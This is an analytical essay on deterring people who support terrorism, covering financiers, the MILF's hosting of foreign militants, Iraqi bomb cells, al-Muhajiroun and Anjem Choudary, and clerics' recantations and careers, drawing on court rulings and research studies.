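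Shortly after September 11, the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, a Somali network that people abroad used to send money home after Somalia's banks collapsed. American officials believed that it was funding a Somali militant group and, through it, bin Laden. The Emirates let the FBI examine the network's books, but the FBI could not establish the link. The United States returned most of the money after al-Barakaat's American operators sued. The Treasury also blocked the assets of two Illinois charities, the Global Relief Foundation and the Benevolence International Foundation, while still investigating them. The blocks required only a midlevel official's signature and lasted 10 or 11 months, which effectively closed both charities. The head of Benevolence was later convicted of an offense unrelated to terrorism, and by mid-2004 prosecutors had not charged Global Relief or its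 staff with any crime.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent more than a decade trying to clear his name. The United States and the United Nations listed him in October 2001 as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European freeze as it applied to him, because he could not answer the accusations or have a court review them properly. European officials then sent him a summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010. The UN removed him in 2012, and in 2013 the Court of Justice held that the stated reasons were either too vague or unsupported by evidence. The United States removed him from its list in 2014.

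The judges had to decide only whether the authorities had justified listing Kadi, not whether he had ever given money to terrorists. But listing people on secret evidence, with no reliable way off the list, undermines the promise that those who hold back will be safe. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list, partly in response to rulings like Kadi's. This made the procedure fairer and gave listed donors a reason to stop giving.

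Roth and colleagues note that charities lost donations after officials identified them as likely channels for terrorist funds. This was the intended effect on charities that did divert money, but some American Muslims also became afraid to give to lawful ones. The American Civil Liberties Union reported in 2009 that donors feared prosecution for gifts they had made in good faith, and that FBI agents had questioned some of them about their giving. In a speech in Cairo that June, President Obama acknowledged that American rules had made it harder for Muslims to fulfill the duty of zakat.

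In Pakistan, places with more charities had fewer attacks in the months after Ramadan began. Limodio suggests this is because charities provide services people need. If so, frightening donors away from lawful charities could do more harm than losing the donors' goodwill. American Muslim groups asked the government for a list of charities they could safely give to, but officials declined, and the Treasury identified only the organizations to avoid.

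## Logisticians, bomb-makers and hosts

Terrorist groups need people who can turn money into explosives, forged papers and a safe place to train. RAND's table left the entry for what logisticians value blank, and two American campaigns of the 2000s suggest different ways to fill it. In the southern Philippines, the United States threatened the political goals of a rebel army that sheltered foreign terrorists. In Iraq, it killed or captured the men who ran roadside-bomb cells.

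### A host with something to lose

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) fought for self-rule for the Moros, the Muslims of the southern Philippines. Its founder, Hashim Salamat, had broken with an older Moro movement and taken several thousand fighters with him. That movement made peace with the government in 1996, and within a month the army and the MILF were fighting.

The MILF also hosted foreign militants. Intelligence sources cited by Trager and Zagorcheva said that it opened Camp Abubakar, its main base, to them at bin Laden's request. Three more camps for Arabs, Malaysians and Indonesians followed in the 1990s. A member of Jemaah Islamiyah, the group behind the 2002 Bali bombings, taught bomb-making at an MILF camp. Few other armed groups held territory where foreigners could train, especially after al-Qaeda lost Afghanistan, so few could have replaced the MILF in this role.

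Military force had not ended the arrangement. Fighting in 1999 drove 90,000 civilians from their homes and pushed the MILF toward an apparent alliance with the communist New People's Army. In 2000 the army overran Camp Abubakar, but the MILF kept fighting, and Jemaah Islamiyah soon replaced the camp it had lost.

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that governments could still deter the MILF from hosting terrorists, even if they could not deter it from rebelling. The group's main goal was autonomy, not al-Qaeda's worldwide war. It condemned the September 11 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for jihad against the United States. Washington had little stake in who governed Mindanao, the large southern island where the MILF was based, and Manila seemed willing to grant many of the group's aims in peace talks. The two governments could therefore threaten to withhold those gains if the group hosted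 terrorists.

The main threat was to add the MILF to the American list of foreign terrorist organizations. In May 2003 the American ambassador, Francis Ricciardone, publicly linked the listing to attacks on civilians. He also warned that the MILF's area would lose $30 million in American aid unless the group cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiyah. American troops had just helped the Philippine army attack Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group nearby, so the MILF could see that it might be attacked too. To be left alone, it had to stop sheltering the foreigners and help the authorities find them, but it did not have to disarm or drop its cause.

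Threatening the MILF's chance of winning autonomy deters its leaders less when that chance is already low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they value autonomy at 200 and the benefits of hosting Jemaah Islamiyah at 10. If talks are going well, they might have a 0.5 chance of autonomy, which American hostility over the hosting would cut to 0.4. Hosting then loses them 20 (0.1 × 200) and brings in 10, so they stop. If talks are going badly and the chance is only 0.1, a cut by the same fifth, to 0.08, loses them only 4, so they continue hosting.

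In May 2002 the MILF and Manila agreed to create an Ad Hoc Joint Action Group to isolate kidnappers and other criminals in MILF areas. That November the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiyah operatives. It also shared intelligence with the army on Abu Sayyaf and on a kidnapping gang that included some former MILF members.

Trager and Zagorcheva consider this a good test of deterrence. The MILF had worked with al-Qaeda before, so it would probably have done so again if nothing had changed. But the promise came before the public warnings of 2003. Trager and Zagorcheva assume that officials had also made threats in private, which is plausible but hard to check.

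### What the guests experienced

Later evidence showed that the promise was also hard to keep. The Institute for Policy Analysis of Conflict (IPAC), a research group in Jakarta, interviewed five Indonesians who had known Zulkifli bin Hir, a Malaysian militant called Marwan. IPAC's *Killing Marwan in Mindanao* (2015) describes the bargain from the perspective of the people the MILF was supposed to expel.

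By early 2004, more than a year after the promise, two of the Bali bombers, Umar Patek and Dulmatin, were teaching bomb-making at a camp of about 20 people at Pawas, on Mindanao. The MILF commander who handled relations with foreign militants protected them. Marwan joined them there and was bored. The MILF let them train but forbade them to carry out attacks.

Other MILF commanders pressed the protector to stop protecting his guests, and in early 2005 the Pawas group joined forces with Abu Sayyaf leaders who were hiding on Mindanao. The army attacked them almost everywhere they went. That July it began a land and air assault on their new camp that lasted more than a month and killed six men. The survivors concluded that the MILF had abandoned them, because soldiers could have reached the camp only through MILF territory. In September they left for Jolo, an Abu Sayyaf stronghold.

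IPAC credits these expulsions to the government's willingness to share information with the MILF. The timing fits, because the two sides had agreed on working rules for the joint group only in December 2004. Crisis Group's *Philippines Terrorism* (2005) likewise described the MILF as distancing itself from Jemaah Islamiyah, but added that this was pushing individual Jemaah Islamiyah members toward Abu Sayyaf. Trager and Zagorcheva had hoped that deterrence would divide terrorist groups. Here it separated the MILF from the foreigners, but also drove the foreigners closer to Abu Sayyaf.

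Some MILF commanders went on sheltering Jemaah Islamiyah members. When police commandos broke into Marwan's house in 2006, his MILF neighbors killed three of the commandos. That October he helped arrange money for bombings that killed eight people in three towns. The following spring, a Crisis Group briefing still described "inactive" Jemaah Islamiyah members as under MILF protection, according to Davao Today's *In New Report, Group Says ‘Inactive’ JI Members in Philippines Under MILF* (2007).

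Manila was also failing to do its part. Crisis Group's *The Philippines* (2008) reported that the peace talks were deadlocked and that the government had neglected the joint group. It warned that such arrangements depend on real progress toward a peace agreement, which also follows from the invented numbers. Later that year the Philippine Supreme Court blocked a deal on Moro land, and the talks collapsed.

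### Force against Abu Sayyaf

Abu Sayyaf had a few hundred members and lived largely off ransoms. From January to July 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation to crush the group and free three hostages. They killed several hundred fighters and rescued one hostage, but the other two died. Most of the group's leaders survived, and it moved from the island of Basilan to Jolo and carried out more bombings.

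Trager and Zagorcheva argue that force gives groups under attack a reason to help each other, and IPAC's account supports them. In 2003 Jemaah Islamiyah's military commander urged Abu Sayyaf's leaders to move to Mindanao, where his men could protect them. Some went and trained at a Jemaah Islamiyah camp. Contacts they made there led to the February 2004 bombing of a ferry, which killed more than 100 people. Jemaah Islamiyah also had reason to want allies, since police were arresting its members across the region.

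But force later achieved more than Trager and Zagorcheva could have known when they wrote. An offensive that began in August 2006 killed about 60 Abu Sayyaf fighters, including their leader, Khadafi Janjalani. Umar Patek and Dulmatin realized they were drawing attacks on their hosts and decided to leave. The Combating Terrorism Center's *U.S. Security Assistance to the Philippines* describes American help against Abu Sayyaf as a success, and Crisis Group agreed that the campaign had helped drive Abu Sayyaf from its strongholds.

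Marwan arrived in Jolo in July 2007. His brother in California had been sending him money and guns, but American police arrested the brother at about that time, and Abu Sayyaf supported Marwan out of its ransom income instead. In February 2012 the Philippine air force bombed a hamlet where it thought he was staying. He escaped, but the strike killed a senior Abu Sayyaf commander. Another commander, Radullan Sahiron, blamed Marwan for the death and ordered him off the island.

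Under threat of death, Sahiron did what the MILF's leaders had done to protect their hopes of autonomy. The threat worked because he thought the air strikes would follow Marwan, so he could easily make himself safer by sending Marwan away. The air force had probably not meant to offer him that option.

Abu Sayyaf's experience is a weak guide to what force would have done to the MILF. The MILF was far larger, and Manila could grant part of what it wanted. Abu Sayyaf mostly wanted ransoms, which no government could acceptably promise.

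### The raid at Mamasapano

Marwan returned to Mindanao and eventually found shelter with Ameril Umbra Kato, who had been one of the commanders the MILF's leaders found hardest to control. Kato broke away in 2010 because the leaders had returned to peace talks, and he founded the Bangsamoro Islamic Freedom Fighters. The faction protecting Marwan pledged allegiance to the Islamic State in 2014. The prospect of autonomy had given the MILF's leaders a reason to behave, but it gave none to a commander who rejected the talks.

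On January 25, 2015, police commandos killed Marwan near the town of Mamasapano, in an area held by Kato's fighters inside MILF territory. The police had not told the MILF they were coming because they feared a leak. In 2012 they had asked the MILF's permission for a raid, and Marwan had vanished before it took place. MILF fighters surrounded one police company and fought it for hours. The battle killed 44 police officers and 18 MILF members. The police commander first called the government's head of the joint group at 5:37 that morning, more than an hour after Marwan died.

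Accounts differ on whether Marwan was worth the risk. The United States had offered $5 million for him, and the police commander called him one of the most notorious bomb experts in the world. IPAC's sources said he knew little about bombs and was scared of them, and one called him "a little snake who has been blown up into a dragon". But a host or fixer can matter more than a technician. The Inquirer's *Marwan facilitator of jihadists, says security exec* reports that Cesar Garcia, the Philippine national security adviser, defended the raid by saying that Marwan linked militants across Southeast Asia. The Jamestown Foundation's *From Jemaah Islamiya to Islamic State* also says he helped turn Philippine militants from al-Qaeda toward the Islamic State.

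The raid nearly wrecked the government's bargain with the MILF. In March 2014 the two sides had signed a comprehensive peace agreement that promised the Moros an autonomous region, and Congress was debating the law to create it. After the deaths at Mamasapano, senators doubted the MILF's good faith, and the bill lapsed. In 2017 militants loyal to the Islamic State, led by Isnilon Hapilon of Abu Sayyaf and two brothers named Maute, seized the city of Marawi and held it for five months. The MILF did not join them, and it helped the government evacuate civilians.

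The Philippine Congress finally passed the law creating the new region in 2018, and voters approved it early the next year. Murad Ebrahim, the MILF's chairman, became interim head of the region's government. By then the MILF's leaders had government posts and a budget to lose, as well as hopes. The United States never put the group on its terrorist list.

This record supports a narrower claim than Trager and Zagorcheva's. The threat seems to have made the MILF's leaders less willing to host terrorists, mainly from 2005, once the joint group was working. It did not restrain every commander, and the accommodation took about 17 years, from the first promise of cooperation to the creation of the new region. Local politics may also explain much of the leaders' restraint, since they needed the Philippine government's trust regardless of what the United States did.

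### Roadside bombs in Iraq

Iraq's insurgents built their roadside bombs from cheap, common materials used in farming and paint-making. The bombs had caused about 63 percent of the American-led coalition's casualties by the end of 2007. The Americans responded partly by hunting the leaders of local cells, whom they called "high-value individuals".

The best-known evidence on this campaign comes from the journalist Andrew Cockburn, whose book *Kill Chain* (2015) describes a secret study by Rex Rivolo, an analyst at General Ray Odierno's Baghdad headquarters. *How Assassination Sold Drugs and Promoted Terrorism* (Cockburn, 2015) summarizes the study. Rivolo listed 200 local leaders whom the Americans killed or captured between June and October 2007, then examined attacks nearby over the next 30 days. Attacks rose by 40 percent within three kilometers of the leader's base and by 20 percent within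 five. Rivolo told Odierno that the strategy was counterproductive.

Cockburn attributes this to the new commanders, who took over at once and were usually younger, more aggressive and eager to prove themselves. His brother, writing in The Independent, adds that al-Qaeda expected to lose its local leaders and kept replacements ready to take over within 24 hours. The men they replaced were often tired or short of ideas. Rivolo had seen something similar in the drug trade. The US street price of cocaine fell from about $80 to $60 a gram while police were hunting Pablo Escobar, and Rivolo thought breaking up a dominant cartel had let in competitors.

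Nobody outside the government can check Rivolo's figures, because the study is unpublished and Cockburn's account is the only detailed one. Cockburn's descriptions also vary. In 2015 he wrote of 200 leaders killed or captured, but *No More Mr. Nice Iranian Guy* (Cockburn, 2026) refers to "several hundred killings". His brother's article relies on the book, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The comparison has weaknesses even if the figures are right. The Americans probably went after leaders where violence was already rising, and raids bring in soldiers, who are targets for bombs. An increase from 10 attacks to 14 might therefore have happened without the leader's removal. Rivolo could have compared these places with ones where the leader escaped, as Johnston did in his study of insurgencies, but Cockburn mentions no such comparison. On the other hand, violence in Iraq as a whole began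 to fall in the middle of 2007, so a before-and-after comparison should have tended to show a decrease. That makes a 40 percent increase harder to dismiss.

Braithwaite and Johnson (2011) studied a similar question in *Space–Time Modeling of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency in Iraq*. They used the coalition's records for the first half of 2005, which list 3,775 roadside-bomb explosions, 1,416 raids and 1,614 discoveries of weapons caches. They counted how many explosions followed each kind of operation within a given distance and number of weeks, then shuffled the dates 99 times to see how many would follow by chance. If 30 explosions followed nearby within a week, for example, and the shuffled records averaged 20, the ratio of actual to chance explosions would be 1.5.

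Braithwaite and Johnson found that bombings became more common than chance would predict in the weeks and months after operations that affected many bystanders. Bombings became less common after better-aimed operations that took away the insurgents' means of attack. In one passage, Braithwaite and Johnson describe raids as more discriminating than cordoning off and searching whole areas, and in another as less so, but they consistently treat seizing a weapons cache as well aimed.

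If both studies are right, removing a cell's explosives worked better than removing its commander, perhaps because commanders were easier to replace. But Braithwaite and Johnson did not examine the killing of leaders, and they studied a different year. They also found that operations followed bombings more consistently than the reverse, which is a reason to be careful with Rivolo's result too.

### An offer that can be withdrawn

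A bomb cell commander already on an American target list could expect a raid whether or not he stopped, but the MILF's leaders could avoid an American terrorist listing by giving up something they valued much less than autonomy.

Many insurgents in Iraq did get an offer. In 2006 and 2007 Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, and tens of thousands of men, many of them former insurgents, made local truces with the Americans, who paid many of them to guard their own neighborhoods. The Americans could stop paying and resume the raids if the men went back to planting bombs. Long War Journal's *‘Why the violence … declined in Iraq,’ 5 years later* (2012) summarizes a study by Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, who concluded from records of 193,264 incidents and 70 interviews with coalition officers that the extra American troops sent in 2007 reduced violence only because this uprising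 was under way. The tribes had their own quarrel with al-Qaeda, so the offer does not deserve all the credit. But the Americans made it in the same months when, by Cockburn's account, killing insurgent commanders was producing more attacks.

A threat to a group's political goal can also keep working because the government has not carried it out. When Western governments listed the New People's Army as terrorists and froze its foreign assets, it announced that it would combine forces with the MILF, which was still unlisted and so had a reason to keep its distance from terrorists. Similarly, killing a cell's commander ends any leverage over him, and the government has to persuade his successor afresh. Peace talks can resume after a breakdown, as the MILF's did after 2008, because both sides still have leaders who can negotiate.

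Bargains like this require somebody who can speak for the hosts and make them obey. The MILF's leaders could do so only in part, and nobody outside an Iraqi cell that replaced its commander within a day could promise the cell's good behavior. Bargains also carry a risk that raids do not. As Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge, other groups may see the accommodation and demand the same treatment, and an armed group that shelters no terrorists might decide to shelter some to get more attention.

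## Recruiters and clerics

Recruiters and clerics do most of their work for a terrorist group by talking. This makes them easier to find than bomb-makers, because a preacher who hides loses his audience. A government can usually learn his name and threaten his liberty, his job or his reputation. But his listeners see the threat too, and may trust him more if he keeps preaching after prison. If he recants, they may decide that the police forced him to and find another preacher. Democracies also punish only some kinds of speech, so a careful speaker can often avoid prison by choosing different words.

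### Al-Muhajiroun and the edge of the law

Al-Muhajiroun, Arabic for "the Emigrants", broke away from the Islamist party Hizb ut-Tahrir in Britain in 1996. Its leader, Omar Bakri Mohammed, wanted to turn Britain into an Islamic state. Anjem Choudary, then a lawyer, worked as his assistant, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Al-Muhajiroun's European Recruiting Pipeline*. The group preached in the street, burned replica flags and tried to provoke newspapers into covering it. Kenney (2019) estimates in *What is to be Done about al-Muhajiroun?* that at its peak, around 2000, the group had no more than 200 dedicated members and several hundred supporters.

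Its activists professed a "covenant of security", under which they would not attack people in Britain as long as the government protected their lives and livelihoods and let them preach. This resembled a deterrence bargain, with permission to preach as the reward for restraint.

At first, British law gave preachers considerable freedom. In 2006, activists protested outside the Danish embassy in London against cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. One of them, Mohammed Rahman, carried placards calling on others to behead people who insult Islam and said he wanted to see "another 9/11" all over Europe. He eventually received four years in prison for soliciting murder and for racially threatening or abusive words. Anjem Choudary was fined for failing to give written notice of the march. Holroyde (2016), the judge who sentenced both men ten years later in *R v Anjem Choudary and Mohammed Rahman*,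 drew this contrast, calling Rahman "something of a hothead" and Choudary "more calculating".

Parliament had already begun to narrow that room with the Terrorism Act 2006, passed after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005. The act made it a crime to encourage terrorism even indirectly, for example by glorifying past attacks as something to imitate. It also widened the government's power to ban organizations. The ICT's *Will the ban on the Al Muhajiroun successor groups work?* explains that under the Terrorism Act 2000, ministers could ban a group that took part in terrorism, prepared for it, promoted it or encouraged it. The 2006 act made clear that glorifying terrorism counted. Once a group is banned, it is a crime to belong to it or invite support for it.

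The government used the new power in July 2006 against two of al-Muhajiroun's offshoots, al-Ghurabaa and the Saved Sect. It did not ban al-Muhajiroun itself, which Bakri had publicly disbanded in 2004. In 2009, when Choudary was planning to relaunch the group under its old name, he told The Independent that it "was never illegal in the first place". The government banned it in January 2010, along with a newer offshoot, Islam4UK. It banned another, Muslims Against Crusades, in November 2011, and more in June 2014. In all, it listed eleven groups in four rounds. Kenney has counted 181 names that the network used in Britain and abroad.

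In 2011 the home secretary, Theresa May, said the organization should not be able to continue "by simply changing its name". Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, asked how she could prevent this, since the group usually came back after a few weeks with a new name and web address. In *Al Muhajiroun and Islam4UK*, Raymond (2010) considered the government's grounds for the 2010 ban valid but noted that the ban had also given the group more publicity.

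The activists responded to other kinds of pressure in the same way. When the police cracked down on their street stalls, they moved them, took down the most provocative signs and emphasized religion over politics. When they could no longer book large halls, they lied to get other venues, met in smaller ones and put their lectures online. After Bakri left Britain in 2005 and the government barred him from returning, they talked to him over the internet while his senior students ran the group.

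Choudary's followers learned the same caution. In 2008 police in Stoke-on-Trent raided five houses, including the family home of a young activist named Usman Khan. Investigators spent 18 months searching 330,000 computer files, after which prosecutors decided they had no realistic chance of convicting him (New Statesman, 2020). Khan later pleaded guilty to taking part in a terrorist plot. In November 2019, after his release, he killed two people near London Bridge. His earlier care to stay within the law was little evidence of what he was willing to do.

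### How Choudary crossed the line

In 2014 Choudary finally misjudged what the law allowed. The government banned the Islamic State in late June, and on July 2 the group declared a caliphate, a state that claims the allegiance of all Muslims. Choudary met associates in London that evening, then sent his wife the message "done". Within days an oath of allegiance bearing his name appeared online. In late August he gave two internet lectures on how to judge a caliphate and on the duties of a caliph.

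Choudary's lectures sounded scholarly, and at his trial he claimed to have been discussing the idea of an Islamic state rather than the group Islamic State. When a listener asked whether it had been right to behead an American journalist, Choudary replied that it was not for him to say. Holroyde, the judge, accepted that nobody had shown a link between the lectures and any particular act of violence. But he found that Choudary had called the caliphate legitimate and told Muslims to obey its leader, which amounted to inviting support for a banned group. He sentenced Choudary to five and a half years in prison.

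The offense dated from 2000, but a lecture in support of the Islamic State could not have broken that law in May, because the group was not yet on the government's list of banned organizations. Choudary surely knew about the ban, and perhaps he thought his scholarly phrasing would protect him. Perhaps the caliphate also mattered so much to him that he took more risk than usual, since he later described its creation as the most significant event of his lifetime.

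Prison stopped Anjem Choudary for a while. He was released in October 2018 on licence, the British form of parole, and could be sent back for breaking its conditions. Wall (2024), in *R v Anjem Choudary & Khaled Hussein*, accepted that he had been unable to direct the organization in custody or on licence. The licence probably worked partly by incapacitation, because it restricted what he could do, and partly by deterrence. He was living at home, but the threat of a quick return to prison was more likely to be carried out than the threats he had evaded for 20 years. This fits the evidence that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity.

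Choudary's licence was due to end in the summer of 2021, and he went back to leading the network. He gave about 30 online lectures to the Islamic Thinkers Society, a small New York group that was al-Muhajiroun under another name. The judge thought he had thinly disguised calls to violence as theology lessons. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *'Historic' Counter Terrorism investigation leads to life sentence for Anjem Choudary*, the London police and MI5, the domestic security service, built the case with help from police in New York and Canada. Undercover officers had infiltrated the network. Choudary had often boasted that nobody had been convicted of belonging to al-Muhajiroun, but in July 2024 a jury found him guilty of membership, of directing a terrorist organization and of encouraging support for it.

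Wall gave Choudary a life sentence with a minimum term of 28 years, less time already served. He will be over 85 before he can apply for parole. Wall listed deterrence among the aims of the sentence but thought nothing could have deterred Choudary himself, saying that no one could divert him "by any form of intervention". For Choudary, the sentence therefore serves as incapacitation. Threats had led him to change his vocabulary, his venues and the names he used, but he kept the role for as long as he was free to perform it.

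### What happened to the followers

Threats seem to have had more effect on ordinary activists, though it is hard to tell whether they left out of fear or boredom. By the time of Kenney's fieldwork, from 2010 to 2015, the network had shrunk to a couple of dozen members and several dozen supporters. Turnover had always been high. Young people joined in their teens and left within a few years, tired of weekly lessons, requests for money and arguments with their parents. They also saw friends outside the group getting on with their careers.

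The long-serving activists were hardly deterred. Prison often raised their standing in the network, and they took official hostility as proof that they were right. Of the 48 activists Kenney interviewed, at least 13, mostly veterans, were still involved when he finished in 2017. Seven had left without turning to violence, and he had lost track of 18. But nine had joined militants in Iraq or Syria or been implicated in a plot in Britain, and police had stopped five more on their way to the war. Those 14 were 29 percent of his interviewees. Kenney warns that the figures cannot be applied to the whole network.

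He also suspects that the government's pressure helped push some of them toward violence. Several of the 14 had been in legal trouble over their activism, and fighting abroad became more attractive as preaching became harder. Under the covenant of security, a government that stops activists from preaching has broken the bargain. Abdulla Muhid, a former member, told the NZ Herald that he thought jailing Choudary had been a mistake because Choudary could control young followers, who were now "freelancing" and being radicalized on the internet.

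The courts took a much less favorable view of Choudary's influence. Kenney got the impression from his interviews that no leader had told activists to move to the Islamic State. Wall, who had heard Choudary give evidence for a week, found it clear that Choudary had encouraged them to go. Even if Muhid is right that Choudary kept some men from attacking Britain, Choudary may have sent others to kill people in Syria.

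Kenney proposes recruiting former activists to befriend young people who are drawn to the group. They would talk less about theology than about wasted time, money and friendships, which had worn down many who left. He doesn't expect this to work on the veterans.

### Recantations in prison

Saudi Arabia and Egypt could jail a preacher without waiting for him to break a carefully worded law, and ask him to recant.

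In May 2003 Saudi police arrested three clerics, Ali al-Khudair, Nasir al-Fahd and Ahmad al-Khalidi, who had defended men the government was hunting as al-Qaeda suspects. Al-Fahd had written a treatise that month arguing that Islamic law permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against the United States. In November and December, after another bombing in Riyadh, each withdrew his earlier rulings on Saudi television.

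Al-Qaeda's Saudi branch dismissed the recantations as made under pressure and kept fighting. Gunmen killed 22 people in Khobar in May 2004, and others attacked the American consulate in Jeddah that December. In 2015, supporters of the Islamic State circulated a pledge of allegiance in al-Fahd's name, supposedly written in prison. If the pledge is genuine, al-Fahd had not truly changed his views, even after nearly 12 years in custody following his television appearance.

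A cleric's recantation in prison is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, because he may recant just to get out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the cleric has changed his mind. A cleric who has will certainly recant, and one who hasn't will recant with a chance of 0.8. Hearing the recantation then raises the listener's estimate only to about 0.35 (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8)). If the cleric were free and had nothing to gain by pretending, the chance of a false recantation might be only 0.05, and the same words would raise the estimate to about 0.9.

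A government that promises prisoners shorter sentences or better treatment gives them a reason to renounce violence, but also a reason to pretend to, and outsiders know this.

The best-known Egyptian case, that of Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, also called Dr. Fadl, relied less on his sincerity. He led the group Egyptian Islamic Jihad before Ayman al-Zawahiri, later bin Laden's deputy, took over. Jihadists used al-Sharif's books as textbooks. Yemen detained him after September 11 and sent him to Egypt in 2004. In November 2007, newspapers in Egypt and Kuwait began serializing a book he had written in prison, *Rationalizing Jihad in Egypt and the World*.

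Al-Sharif argued that al-Qaeda broke the rules of holy war, though he did not reject holy war in principle. He held, for example, that fighters may not kill people because of their nationality. He also held that a man who enters a country on a visa accepts a promise of safety and in return must not harm his hosts, so the September 11 hijackers had betrayed theirs. Readers who suspected that the police had dictated the book could still check its arguments against texts they accepted. Al-Qaeda also could not easily call al-Sharif ignorant, because it had taught recruits from his earlier work.

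Before the book came out, al-Zawahiri tried ridicule, asking in a video whether Egyptian prison cells now had fax machines and whether these ran on the same line as the electric-shock machines. In March 2008 he published a reply of about 200 pages, *The Exoneration*. Al-Sharif answered with another book later that year, still attacking al-Qaeda. But he was still in prison, so his consistency proves little.

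The length of al-Zawahiri's reply suggests he feared that some readers would find al-Sharif convincing. It does not show that many did, or that anyone gave up plans for an attack as a result. Jihadists who already believed that Egyptian prisons produced only forced confessions had an easy reason not to read the book.

### Clerics whose careers fail

A cleric can also lose his job, which the political scientist Richard Nielsen thinks may lead some clerics to preach violence. His book *Deadly Clerics* (2017) describes Muslim clerics as academics who hope for secure posts in universities, mosques and ministries, most of which Middle Eastern governments control. Nielsen calls his explanation "blocked ambition". Clerics who get such posts hardly ever preach violent jihad in public, while those who fail to get one, or lose it, are more likely to.

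Earlier research had often studied only jihadists, so it could not show how they differ from everyone else. For *Deadly Clerics*, Nielsen compiled a list of 11,000 Arabic-speaking clerics with an online presence and drew a sample of 200. Of these, 56 percent had doctorates in Islamic studies and 49 percent had taught at universities. He collected their biographies, including whom they had studied with, because a student's teachers help him find work. In a poster on the project, *Adoption of Jihadi Ideology by Islamic Clerics*, he quotes one person as saying, "You just try to get into people's networks."

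Nielsen then measured how jihadist each cleric's writings were. He downloaded the texts and reduced words to their stems, so that different forms of a word counted as one. A statistical model scored each document, and he combined the documents' scores into one for each cleric. An earlier version of the study, Nielsen (2013), in *The Lonely Jihadist*, covered 27,142 fatwas, articles and books by 101 clerics. (A fatwa is a ruling on a point of Islamic law.)

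Clerics with strong educational networks were more likely to have academic careers and much less likely to become jihadists. Nielsen's dissertation explains this mostly as strategy. A cleric without a state salary needs support from ordinary believers, and preaching jihad helps show them that politicians have not bought him. The book also points to frustration with a system that seems rigged. The chapter *Networks, Careers, and Jihadist Ideology* (2017) also reports that jihadist-leaning fatwas are popular with online audiences of Salafis, who follow a strict form of Sunni Islam.

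If this is right, the threat of dismissal works only until a government carries it out. A cleric with a salary and a title has a reason to be careful. Firing him removes that reason and may give him a reputation for courage. Governments that want quiet clerics might do better to keep a troublesome one in his job, under threat of losing it.

The evidence for the theory is limited, and Nielsen calls it "circumstantial". Universities may reject some clerics because they already hold radical views, in which case the radicalism caused the failed career. To find out which came first, he examined the lives of 15 jihadist clerics. He told MIT News, in *Why some Muslim clerics become jihadists*, that only "a minority" of clerics fit the story, and that about 10 percent of clerics writing online were jihadists. In a sample of 200, that would be about 20 people, a small number for comparisons.

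Formal training may also matter less to the movement than the focus on clerics suggests. In a review of *Deadly Clerics*, Hafez (2018) points out that lay preachers dominated twentieth-century Islamism. Hassan al-Banna, founder of the Muslim Brotherhood, began as a schoolteacher, and Sayyid Qutb, author of the movement's most famous manifesto, was a teacher and literary critic. Choudary was a lawyer. Governments can't discipline such men by controlling university posts, though they can threaten other jobs.

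### Attacking the justification

Al-Sharif's book attacked al-Qaeda's claim that its violence was lawful, and some analysts think such criticism can itself deter. Long and Wilner (2014) argue in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida* that al-Qaeda recruits with a larger story that gives its violence religious meaning. The United States and its allies could make recruitment harder by undermining the religious and ideological reasons that story depends on. Wilner calls this approach deterrence by delegitimization, a counterpart to deterrence by punishment and by denial.

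Davis and Jenkins listed certainty that the act is righteous among the beliefs that make a bomber willing to die. An example with invented numbers shows how much that certainty might matter. Suppose a man values a successful attack at 100 if God approves of it and at −150 if God regards it as murder. If he is 95 percent sure of approval, success is worth 87.5 to him (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 150). If he is 70 percent sure, it is worth 25. With an even chance of success, attacking is worth 43.75 to the confident man and 12.5 to the doubtful one. An expected punishment of 20 would therefore stop only the doubtful man, who still thinks the attack is probably right but fears being wrong.

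The doubt works where police cannot reach, because a believer does not expect to escape God's notice. It may also affect people around the attacker, since a donor or landlord might be willing to help a holy warrior but not a murderer.

Persuasion counts as deterrence under the broad definition but not under Trager and Zagorcheva's stricter one. The distinction matters in practice because a government controls whether it jails people but not whether believers find an argument convincing.

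A more serious objection is that religious ideas may not drive the violence. Nielsen quotes the writer Joshua Foust, who called ideology "a woefully incomplete explanation" for why terrorists choose terror. One version of this objection is that jihadists will find a ruling for whatever they want to do. When the Islamic State burned a captured Jordanian pilot to death, it issued a fatwa justifying the killing, although Islamic law traditionally reserves punishment by fire for God. If justifications are that easy to replace, refuting one achieves little. Another version is that ideas shape only the form violence takes, so without jihadism the same angry young men would have rebelled as communists or nationalists.

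Nielsen thinks nobody can settle conclusively how much clerics influence fighters, since we can't rerun history without the clerics. He cites a survey of 50 jihadist fighters in Syria by Mironova, Mrie and Whitt (2014), in which 63 percent agreed that fatwas affected their decision to fight. Of those surveyed, 84 percent had heard or read the teachings of the ideologue Abu Musab al-Suri, and 49 percent those of Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi. But the sample is small, and a fighter may cite a fatwa because it sounds better than boredom or revenge. He may also know an ideologue's teachings without being influenced by them.

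The choice of messenger is a further problem. In *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Kamolnick (2012) uses Islamic law to argue against al-Qaeda's terrorism and advises American officials who write counterterrorist messages. Like al-Sharif, he tries to argue from premises that jihadists accept. But if Nielsen is right that audiences value clerics who seem independent of governments, a good argument becomes less persuasive when an American official circulates it. The most credible critics are men who have a record in the movement and are not in prison, and governments have little control over what they write.

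### Al-Awlaki after his death

The United States killed the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in a drone strike in September 2011. Al-Awlaki, who was born in America, had preached in California and Virginia before he moved to Yemen and joined al-Qaeda's branch there. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who had exchanged emails with him, shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. In an al-Qaeda video the next year, al-Awlaki called Hasan his student and said he was honored by that.

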